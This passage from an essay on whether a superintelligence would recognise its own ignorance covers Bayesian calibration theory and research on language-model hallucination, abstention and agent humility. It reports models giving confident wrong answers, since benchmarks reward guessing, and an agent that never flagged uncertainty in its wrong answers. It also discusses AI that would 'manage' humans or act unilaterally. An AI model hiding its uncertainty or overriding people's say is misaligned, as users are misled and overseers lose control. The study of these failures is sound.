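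Dawid thought there might be a coherent forecaster who took her record into account so well that she could never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved that no such forecaster exists. The difficulty is easy to see if the weather can respond to the forecast, like the lamp wired to Wolpert's predictor. Suppose it snows whenever the forecaster gives snow a probability below one half, and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points, whatever method the forecaster uses.

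The theorem does allow one useful kind of self-doubt, in which a forecaster notices that her first hunches about rain run too high and lowers them before she announces a figure. But she cannot coherently doubt that her final figures, after all such corrections, are calibrated. So a superintelligence could distrust its memory, its sensors or any one of its modules and still expect its final credences to be calibrated.

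### Certain of success

Dawid's forecaster expects to be calibrated. Related theorems show that Bayesian learners also expect to find the truth in the long run. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this is a defect in Bayesianism, since it makes a kind of arrogance compulsory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

If a learner estimates the bias of a die and leaves every possible bias open, its credence will almost certainly concentrate around the true one as it sees more rolls. But if there are infinitely many possible outcomes, leaving everything open is not enough to guarantee this. As Belot recounts, the statistician David Freedman showed in 1963 that for any true hypothesis and any false one about such a process, some learner leaves the true one open and still grows ever surer of the false one as evidence comes in.

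In Belot's main example, which is harder, a learner sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole string is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block for ever. No finite stretch can settle this, because any stretch could begin either a periodic string or a non-periodic one. Suppose the learner is open-minded, in the sense that whatever it has seen, some further digits would raise its credence in "periodic" to at least one half, and others would lower it below one half. An adversary who knows how it learns can then choose digits that keep raising and lowering its credence in this way, so that it never settles on an answer.

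Belot argues that strings like this are typical in a technical sense, which a game can illustrate. Two players build an endless string by taking turns to add a block of digits of any length. A set of strings is "meagre", or negligibly small, if the second player can always keep the finished string out of it. On every turn, the second player can add a block that makes the open-minded learner change its mind twice. The set of strings on which the learner eventually settles is therefore meagre, so the learner fails on typical strings. Yet the learner, like every Bayesian learner, gives probability zero to the set of strings on which it fails.

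Belot acknowledges that no other method avoids such failures, but he objects that a Bayesian learner can't allow for the possibility that it will fail. It is as sure of eventual success on this problem as on the problem of the die, so its confidence doesn't indicate how hard the problem is.

The philosopher Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the charge depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an endless list of incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, a learner can be certain that a coin will change its behaviour one day while giving probability zero to the change happening on any particular day. Elga imagined a coin that either lands heads about 10 per cent of the time in any finite run but 90 per cent in the infinite long run, or does the reverse. He argued that a learner watching this coin could coherently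 think it might settle on the wrong answer.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues dispute this in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, because Elga's learner is certain at every stage that the change is still to come. If it has seen about 10 per cent heads so far, it is certain that the long-run figure will be 90 per cent. They agree that other examples escape the convergence theorems. For instance, a learner might believe that a coin behaves like a fair one in every finite run but has a long-run figure of either 10 or 90 per cent. This learner is humble about which figure is right only because it has ruled out learning anything about the answer from the tosses it sees.

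They also reject Belot's sense of "typical" as a guide to modesty. Strings in which the proportion of ones settles at one half form a meagre set, and so count as atypical, even though a fair coin produces such a string with probability 1. In a typical string, the running proportion swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. A learner that gave probability zero to every meagre set would have to be certain that coin tosses behaved this way, and no evidence could change its mind. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot does not endorse the conditions this criticism relies on, and that a version of his argument without them is more compelling.

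Cisewski and colleagues start from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two learners agree about which events have probability zero, each is practically certain that shared evidence will bring all their credences together. Cisewski and colleagues would therefore call a learner immodest to the extent that shared evidence cannot bring it into agreement with others. This is a good test for stubbornness, but it does not reveal a missing hypothesis. The two coin learners agreed about which events had probability zero, and shared evidence led them to agree on a falsehood.

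A learner can also avoid Belot's charge by having imprecise credences, such as "between 0.2 and 0.6" instead of a single number. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) notes that the convergence theorems do not hold for such learners. Imprecise credences are also one way to include a catch-all hypothesis in the list.

### Leaving the reserve undefined

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) proposes an "open-minded Bayesianism" in which every list of hypotheses must include a catch-all, covering whatever the others leave out, with a credence above zero. The paper gives the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20 per cent chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive. The chance of that is 10⁻¹⁰ in a clean kitchen and 0.00032 in a careless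 one, so if she considered the two equally likely at first, the odds are now 3.2 million to 1 that the kitchen is careless.

But five positives are very unlikely even in a careless kitchen, so the inspector wonders whether someone contaminated her test strips. If so, every test would be positive. An ordinary Bayesian cannot add this explanation later, because anything left off the original list has probability zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Open-minded Bayesianism lets her separate it from the catch-all, give it a credence as if she had thought of it at the outset, and apply the old evidence to it. If she gives all three explanations equal initial credence, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

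A second rule applies to the hypotheses already on the list. Their credences shrink to make room for the new one, but the ratio between them stays the same. This works for the inspector, because contaminated strips have no bearing on whether the kitchen is more likely to be clean or careless. It would not work for a detective who suspects the butler and the cook equally and then thinks of the service lift, to which only the cook has a key. She has no new suspect, but she should now suspect the cook more than the butler. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that they cover only one kind of change, in which a new hypothesis comes out of the catch-all.

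They do not say how large the catch-all's credence should be. They give it a symbol, τ, and leave its value open. They also use a symbol, *x*, for the probability that the catch-all gives to the evidence. Let *S* be the average probability of the evidence on the listed hypotheses, which is about 0.00016 for the inspector before she thinks of the strips. Her credence in the catch-all after the tests is then

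τx / [τx + (1 − τ)S].

If τ is 0.01 and *x* is 0.1, the tests raise her credence that the truth is not on the list from 1 per cent to 86. With *x* at 0.001, they raise it only to 6 per cent. To choose between these figures, she would have to know how likely five positives are if the truth is something she has not thought of, and the catch-all does not say. "None of the above" makes no predictions. (The coin learner could use its reserve because it had specified which biases the reserve covered.)

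Under open-minded Bayesianism, the inspector can therefore say how many times as probable one listed explanation is as another, or how probable each is *if* the truth is on the list, but not how probable any of them is outright. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation, but it is a serious one for a system that has to act. A surgeon deciding whether to operate needs to know how likely the diagnosis is to be right, not only that it is more likely than the others she has considered.

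Giving a definite value to τ, the confidence a learner reserves for theories nobody has thought of, raises another difficulty, which comes from the philosopher John Earman. Suppose the learner reserves 10 per cent, and each new theory takes half of what remains. The first gets 5 per cent and the tenth only about 0.01 per cent, so later theories start with much less confidence just because they came later. If τ has no definite value, it can't run low in this way.

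*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the proposal also loses a guarantee that ordinary Bayesianism offered. A learner's credences may never merge with the true hypothesis, even after the learner has put that hypothesis on the list, because an endless stream of new hypotheses, each devised to fit the past data perfectly, could keep drawing credence away from it. The paper's remedy is to assume that each new hypothesis would have predicted the past data exactly as well as the learner did, so that it gains no advantage from old evidence. But the inspector's suspicion about the strips rests entirely on old evidence, so a rule that protects the learner from hypotheses made to fit the data will also make it slower to accept a late one that is right.

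The framework also assumes that the learner knows what it might observe. The inspector's catch-all covers every way of assigning probabilities to sequences of positive and negative tests, but it does not cover kinds of results she has never imagined. Someone who lacks the concept of carbon monoxide cannot list "the alarm shows a high level of carbon monoxide" as a possible observation.

### Counting what has turned up once

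For one kind of unknown, it is possible to calculate a figure for the reserve. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good needed to estimate the chance of meeting something that had not yet appeared in their codebreaking records. Good published the method in 1953, and statisticians now call it the Good-Turing estimate. The probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly

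(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 moths in a light trap and finds 50 species represented by a single moth each. She should estimate a probability of about 5 per cent (50/1,000) that the next moth will belong to a species she has not yet caught.

If the naturalist took one moth out of the collection at random, there would be a 5% chance that its species was absent from the other 999, because this is true of exactly 50 of the 1,000 moths. The next moth she catches is in nearly the same position if it comes from the same source as the rest, so its chance of being a new species is also about 5%. This estimate works without a list of possible species or any idea of how many there are.

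Her 5 per cent estimate holds only if the next moth comes from the same source, meaning this trap in this wood at this season. It does not apply to the next valley, or to species that never fly to light, which could be numerous without affecting her count. A superintelligence would face the same restriction when it moved from problems it had practised on to new kinds of problem. A system that chose its own tasks could also lower the estimate by repeating familiar ones. If it repeated them until it had seen each kind at least twice, the formula would give zero, even though new kinds could still appear.

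The naturalist must also be able to tell that a moth is new. If two species look alike to her, she counts them as one and never learns that she missed one. A learner's estimate of what it does not know likewise leaves out anything new that its categories do not distinguish from what it has already seen.

Even when its assumptions hold, the estimate gives only a total. The 5 per cent might consist of 50 unseen species that each make up a thousandth of the moths, or 50,000 that each make up a millionth. The count doesn't show what they look like, or whether one of them is a pest that will destroy the wood. The undefined catch-all has the same limitation. Both methods hold back confidence for the unknown without describing it, because a learner that could describe it would already have it on the list.

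### A thousand beliefs and ten errors

A learner that knows roughly how often it is wrong still has to decide whether that should make it less sure of any particular belief. The philosopher David Makinson raised this problem in 1965 with what he called the paradox of the preface. A writer checks every statement in her long book and believes each one. In the preface she writes that some errors no doubt remain, and she believes that too. Her beliefs cannot all be true, because if every statement in the book is correct, the preface is wrong.

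The conflict disappears if she has credences in place of plain beliefs. Suppose the book contains 1,000 statements and she gives each a credence of 0.99. Suppose also that she regards them as independent, so that learning one was wrong would not change her credence in the others. She should then expect about ten errors. The probability that there are none is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. So she can be almost certain that the book contains mistakes and still be 99 per cent sure of each statement.

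The admission in the preface follows from these credences, so it gives her no reason to lower any of them. Like any learner who has already allowed for some errors, she should become less sure only if she finds more than she expected.

A superintelligence could know for certain that many of its beliefs were false and still be right to act on each of them with great confidence. This limits what follows from the argument that it would know the limits of its own knowledge. Knowing that many of its beliefs are false does matter when the system relies on many beliefs at once. A plan that works only if 100 independent beliefs are all true, each with a credence of 0.99, has only about a 37 per cent chance of working.

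The example assumes that the statements are independent, but beliefs formed by one mind seldom are. Suppose all 1,000 statements come from one timetable, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the railway has replaced it and changed every time in it. The expected number of errors is still ten, but either every statement is wrong or, with 99 per cent probability, none is. Finding one error should therefore destroy confidence in all the rest.

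Most cases lie between these extremes. Dawid reports a remark by the decision analyst J. M. Harrison that someone unsure of his own calibration can never regard two events as independent, because the same person is judging both. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its checking is good, with an error rate of 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is poor, with an error rate of 20 per cent. Its credence in each checked statement should then be 0.971 (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80). If it looks up the answers to 20 of the statements and finds three wrong, its credence that its checking is poor should rise to about 96 per cent, and its credence in each remaining statement should fall to about 0.81. The author who assumed independence would have stayed at 0.99 after the same three errors, even though she had put the chance of that many at only about 1 in 1,000.

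### When general ignorance should count

Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls the theories they may be missing "unconceived alternatives". Wenmackers and Romeijn note that the physicist Pierre Duhem had a similar worry in 1906. If two statements in geometry contradict each other, refuting one proves the other. But in physics, showing that light does not consist of particles doesn't prove that it consists of waves, because light might be something nobody has yet imagined.

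How much this should reduce confidence in a particular claim depends on what the unconceived alternatives would mean for it. For any claim A,

P(A) = (1 − τ) × P(A if the truth is on the list) + τ × P(A if it is not).

Suppose the probability τ that the truth is not on the list is 0.2, and A has a probability of 0.99 if the truth is on the list. If A is just as likely when the truth is not on the list, its overall probability stays at 0.99. If A would certainly be false in that case, its overall probability falls to about 0.79. The same general ignorance can therefore lower the probability of one belief by twenty percentage points without affecting another.

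A physicist in 1900 might have suspected that a theory nobody had thought of would replace Newton's. That would have been no reason to become less sure of the date of the next eclipse, because astronomers had checked such predictions many times and any successor would have to agree with them closely. But it would have been a reason to become less sure that time passes at the same rate for everyone, since that belief rested on the theory and nobody had tested it at very high speeds. Relativity later left predicted eclipse dates almost unchanged and overturned the belief about time.

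The householder with the headaches can make the same distinction without having heard of carbon monoxide. He blames bad sleep because he has ruled out every other cause he can think of, so that belief depends on his list of causes being complete, while his belief about his own address does not. If he admits that there are things about houses he does not understand, he should become less sure that bad sleep is the cause but remain just as sure of his address.

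A learner could estimate τ from its own history. If a fifth of the explanations it once reached by elimination in some field were later replaced by ones it had not considered, then 0.2 is a reasonable starting figure for that field. This record is hard to interpret for a system that keeps improving. The figure may be too high because an earlier version with fewer ideas made the mistakes, or it may be too low if the system has since moved on to harder questions. The record also counts as a success every case in which a better explanation exists but has not yet occurred to the system.

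## Whether present AI systems know what they do not know

If recognising ignorance came with intelligence, the most capable AI systems should already be better at it than weaker ones. Researchers have tested this on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models often state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

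### Scoring an admission of ignorance

To measure calibration, researchers ask a model how confident it is in each answer. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

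n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 45 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.15, so the calibration error is 0.125.

Calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, can be very large on hard tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. A model that answered a tenth of them correctly but assigned 90 per cent confidence to every answer would have an error of 0.8. If it assigned 10 per cent to every answer, its error would be zero, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

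Other measures concern abstention, or declining to answer because one does not know. One is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Another is the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would get perfect marks on both, so they mean little without a measure of how much the model knows.

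A single score can combine the two if it penalises wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A system whose credence in its answer is q can expect to score

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. So it should answer only if its credence exceeds t. With t at 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A system that is 80 per cent sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3), and one that is 70 per cent sure expects to lose 0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) In an ordinary exam t is 0, and a guess can never lower the mark.

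### Calibrated sentences, false statements

The best early evidence that models can judge their own answers came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). According to *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), that paper showed that models can give a probability that their answer is correct when prompted in the right way, and that these probabilities become better calibrated as models get larger, as one would expect if self-knowledge improved with capability.

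Later results were more mixed. Language models first learn to predict text, in pretraining. In post-training, developers adjust them to be useful, partly by rewarding the responses they want. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite several studies in which the confidence models expressed in words was a poor guide to their accuracy, though one work they cite found that further training could make it a better guide.

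Even a calibrated model can state falsehoods. A pretrained model with no information about someone's birthday might appropriately give each date a probability of 1/365. But when it writes a sentence stating the birthday, it has to pick one date, and the sentence doesn't show how unlikely that date was.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the training text contains no errors. Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid, including "I don't know", and E the set of plausible statements that are false. Anyone can then use the model as a judge, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and rejecting it otherwise. The test for this judge is an equal mix of valid statements, drawn as they occur in the source of the training text, and falsehoods picked at random. The theorem is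 that

share of falsehoods in the model's output ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and how often they occur.

The judge can err by accepting falsehoods or by rejecting valid statements. If it accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. If it rejects a tenth of the valid statements, a calibrated model must also assign about a tenth of its probability to statements below that threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so falsehoods make up the rest. The fraction of falsehoods accepted plus the fraction of valid statements rejected equals twice the judge's error rate, because each kind of statement makes up half the test.

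Birthdays are hard for the judge because they follow no pattern. For such facts, a second theorem sets a minimum error rate for a calibrated pretrained model, roughly equal to the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. This share is the Good-Turing estimate used earlier for moths. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts 2/364, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from that share, where N is the number of training examples, and it holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18 per cent. With 10,000 examples, the last term alone is 0.9, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

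The theorems also assume that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains, and the second assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher, since real text contains mistakes. But they do not claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a table of answers and a calculator, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood, though it would be a badly calibrated predictor of text. The title of their paper's forerunner, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), can mislead because "calibrated" refers to the probabilities of sentences. A system can decline to answer and still be perfectly calibrated in the confidence it reports to its users.

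### Why post-training leaves the guessing in

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have a reason not to, because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy. GPT-5-mini overtook it once the instructions stated how the answers would be scored.

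This explains why a developer might prefer a model that guesses, but not how much of the guessing comes from the tests. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose makers released versions from successive stages of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the early stages, in which the model learns from sample responses and people's preferences, made it abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question. The last stage rewarded the model for answers that a program verified as correct, and it abstained less afterwards. The researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut correctness also makes a model less likely to abstain on questions that have no clear answer.

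Kalai and colleagues also tested whether current models could follow the threshold rule when told the penalty. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with instructions equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by answering nothing. At a penalty of 3, a calibrated model that followed the rule would be right in more than 75 per cent of the answers it gave, but all four models were right less often than that.

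The researchers had each model answer twice independently, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. This raised every model's score under the stated penalties but lowered accuracy under ordinary grading, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have left it out.

The proposed scoring has limits, which the two papers partly acknowledge. It treats all errors alike, although a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. It also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, whereas an unsure person might give a vaguer answer or ask a clarifying question.

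### Unanswerable questions

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions collected from 20 datasets. Some of the questions lack necessary information, as when a dog owner writes that the vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone and asks how much to give, but does not say what the dog weighs. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each response was an abstention, and its judgements matched those of human markers 88 per cent of the time on a sample.

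The models' performance varied widely between datasets. They did almost perfectly on a set of famous unknowns but hardly ever abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and on average the largest abstained about as well as the smallest. Accuracy did not reliably predict abstention either. Models that solved arithmetic problems more accurately were also better at abstaining when a problem lacked information, but models that answered current-affairs questions more accurately were worse at abstaining when a question was out of date.

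Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24 per cent on average, and lowered it even on mathematical and scientific questions, the subjects for which the training was designed. The models often invented information missing from the question. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention on the unanswerable ones stayed level or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar experiment.

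These models belong to the generation of GPT-4o and o1, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the best models of autumn 2026 abstain. Comparing a model with its own reasoning version is more useful, because their training differs mainly in the part being tested, but there are only two such pairs. Some of the questions also have little to do with ignorance, because they ask for an opinion, and a model that gives one may know that others disagree.

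None of these failures comes from the formal limits on what a program can know about itself. It is easy to notice that a question omits the dog's weight. Both ordinary and reasoning models also abstained more often when a prompt listed the situations in which they should not answer, with little increase in needless refusals.

### Accuracy and restraint in the models of autumn 2026

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company Artificial Analysis runs the test and publishes three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Declining to answer does not change the net score, so by the threshold rule a model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure. The hallucination rate is the number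 of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate. Its rate was 28 per cent, less than a third of the rate for either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The highest net scores are 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, at 68 per cent. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 must get 22 per cent wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 10 per cent. The same calculation gives the remaining figures in this table. Scores from the two versions of the test are not directly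 comparable.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

Fable 5.1 knows more than Carbon, but when it does not know something, it gives a wrong answer about seven times in ten. Carbon does so about once in nine. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer instead of 1, the same answers would earn Fable 5.1 a score of about 2 and Carbon about 45. (A model that knew of the higher penalty might decline more often.)

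The lowest hallucination rate in the new version is 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's net score is not among the three highest, so it is at most 46, which means Argon answered no more than about half the questions correctly. On an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. A model that knows very little can get such a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

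A little knowledge can make it harder for a model to recognise what it does not know. Someone who speaks no Portuguese can safely decline every question in Portuguese, but someone who speaks a little has to judge whether she has understood each one. A model that learns more faces more questions that require this judgement, so it has to judge better just to keep its hallucination rate from rising.

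Still, a model can show restraint without knowing less. On the first version of the test, the best net score rose from 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on one list, to 44, for GPT-6 Astra on a later one. Carbon combines a low hallucination rate with more correct answers than GPT-5.5 gave on the easier version. But the figures are evidence against the idea that restraint follows from knowledge, because the most accurate model gives wrong answers, rather than declining to answer, on most of the questions it cannot answer correctly.

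### Agents that notice a conflict and do not report it

Many AI systems now work as agents. An agent is a language model joined to software, sometimes called a harness, that lets it search the web, run programs and work through a task in many steps. An agent can therefore find evidence that it was wrong.

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied what agents do with such evidence. They first put questions to each model without any tools and asked whether it stood by its answers. They kept the questions on which the model was firmly wrong and gave them to the agent built on that model, this time with its tools. Then they scored three kinds of behaviour:

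- Identify: whether the agent noted a conflict or gap while it was working.
- Solve: whether it then made a fresh attempt to resolve the problem, such as a new search, and finished properly.
- Escalate: whether, when its final answer was wrong, it told the user that something was uncertain.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the best at noticing conflicts on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, scoring 90 per cent on a measure that combines catching real conflicts with avoiding false alarms. It also answered 55 per cent of the 116 questions correctly, more than any other agent, but it expressed no uncertainty in any of its roughly 52 wrong answers. An agent built on Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, a far smaller model, answered only 8 per cent correctly but flagged uncertainty in 41 per cent of its wrong answers. Across all the agents and question sets, the fitted rate of flagging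 fell from about 38 per cent where accuracy was low to under 10 per cent where it was high.

A user who relied on the more accurate agent would be misled less often, but would get no warning when it happened.

The trend rests on five combinations of model and harness, so it could reflect the harnesses as much as the models. Each model also faced different questions, since each was firmly wrong about different things. Some sets were tiny. On GAIA, another set of multi-step tasks, Claude Code answered nine of 11 questions correctly and flagged one of its two wrong answers, which gives a flagging rate of 50 per cent. Another language model, GPT-5, did the scoring. When three people marked samples of the same material, GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 70 per cent of cases for Identify and 72 per cent for Escalate. The people agreed with one another somewhat more often.

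Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, whose questions require reading many documents, the agent running GPT-5 (GPT-5.2, according to an appendix) flagged 60.7 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 1.6 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 per cent. Claude Code flagged 60.8 per cent, up from 13.9 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 8.3 to 3.7 per cent. The Nemotron agent flagged exactly as many as before, and its accuracy fell from 30.2 to 11.1 per cent.

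Most of the agents could therefore express doubt when told to. But the flagging rate counts only wrong answers, so an agent that added a warning to every answer would score 100 per cent. We would also need to know how often the agents flagged right answers to judge whether the instruction made them better at telling when they were wrong.

### Doubt inside the system

When a model gives a confident wrong answer, its training may have left it with no sign of the error, or it may have a sign that does not affect its answer. Several findings point to the second possibility. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, yet fail to abstain when it cannot. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, helped predict whether its answers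 were true. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often wrote down doubts in their working but still gave a definite answer.

Engineers may be able to read such signals directly, but the existence of the signals does not establish that the model itself has access to them. A blood test can show that a patient is short of iron although she feels nothing unusual. If she says "I may be short of iron", she may only be repeating what people with her diet usually say. Similarly, a language model has read a great deal about which questions are hard. It could say "I am not sure" about an obscure birthday because people are generally unsure about such things, without drawing on any information about its own state.

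An experimenter could test whether a self-report rests on access to an internal state by changing the state, keeping the question the same and seeing whether the report changes too. Another test is whether the model predicts its own mistakes better than a second model that has seen the same questions and answers. Neither a signal that researchers can read nor doubt expressed in the written working is enough to show such access. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that the working may mislead readers about how the model reached its answer.

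A system may not need that kind of access, because comparing repeated answers to the same question requires only the answers themselves. Anyone who saw DeepSeek-V3 give three different birthdays for one man could tell that it did not know the date. But this method misses mistakes that a system repeats consistently, like that of the passenger with the old timetable, who will say 23:10 every time he is asked.

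### Questions without an answer key

A possible superintelligence would be trained differently from these systems, and training evidently matters. The last stage of post-training made Tülu 3 abstain less, and adding one sentence of instructions led agents to give many more warnings. If developers rewarded expressing doubt when it is warranted as heavily as they now reward correct answers, a future system might do much better than present ones. But its success would not prove that intelligence brings self-knowledge, since the self-knowledge might have come from its training.

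*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of its research, says that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain. This works only if the model's uncertainty matches how likely it is to be wrong. To reward or measure that match, someone has to know which answers are right. Every test described here has an answer key, or at least a reliable list of questions that have no answer.

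A superintelligence would be most valuable on questions that nobody else can answer, but people would have no answer key for those questions. They could still check some of its answers, by comparing forecasts with what happened or using a program to verify a formal proof. For the rest, they would have to assume that a system calibrated on the questions they could check was also calibrated on the others, even though the two sets of questions might differ.

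An answer key can also contain the same mistakes as the system being tested. Physics examiners in 1900 would have given full marks to the answer that time passes at the same rate for everyone. A system that gave this answer with 99 per cent confidence would have seemed knowledgeable and well calibrated, and no test the examiners could have written would have revealed the mistake.

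## Whether knowing its own ignorance would restrain a powerful system

A superintelligence that recognised its own ignorance would need a further reason to hold back. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis, for example, gives antibiotics at once, because waiting for the laboratory could kill the patient. A surgeon who is unsure whether a lump is cancer takes a small sample before operating. Both are uncertain, but they act differently because their mistakes would have different consequences.

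### Humility by design

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that developers should design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and "multilateral", and that they probably could. A humble thinker who disagrees with someone still sees a real chance that the other person is right. For example, a professor who has taught Kant for decades can allow that a student may have understood a passage better, even if he could win any argument with her. It helps him to imagine an expert who takes the student's side, and a superintelligence could similarly imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it.

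A cautious system would take a small step, then wait to see how others react. A multilateral one would seek the approval of people and of differently designed AI systems, without manipulating them. Schwitzgebel objects to theories on which an agent should do whatever it calculates to be best, because they make everyone "a decider for the world". Suppose a hundred systems independently judge whether a dangerous experiment is safe, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If any of them can go ahead alone, there is about a 63 per cent chance that the experiment takes place.

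Schwitzgebel says that caution is "often" a corollary of humility, and that developers could probably instil caution directly. Humility does not guarantee caution, since a professor can admit that his student may be right and still give her a low mark.

Schwitzgebel also offers philosophical Daoism as a model. A Daoist superintelligence might value people as a nature lover values wild animals, and leave them alone. A reader, Jared Harris, replied that such a system could slide into protecting "natural beauty" against people's wishes, or into steering them without their noticing. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. A later comment made the stronger objection that this attitude would give a system almost unlimited licence to "manage" humans. Rangers who admire wolves, for example, still sedate and collar them. A system could be humble about how little it understands of nature without giving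 people any say in what it does.

### Older and stronger powers

A superintelligence might also hold back for fear of something stronger than itself. In the draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. The host could include advanced civilisations elsewhere in a large universe, whoever is running our world if it is a simulation, or gods.

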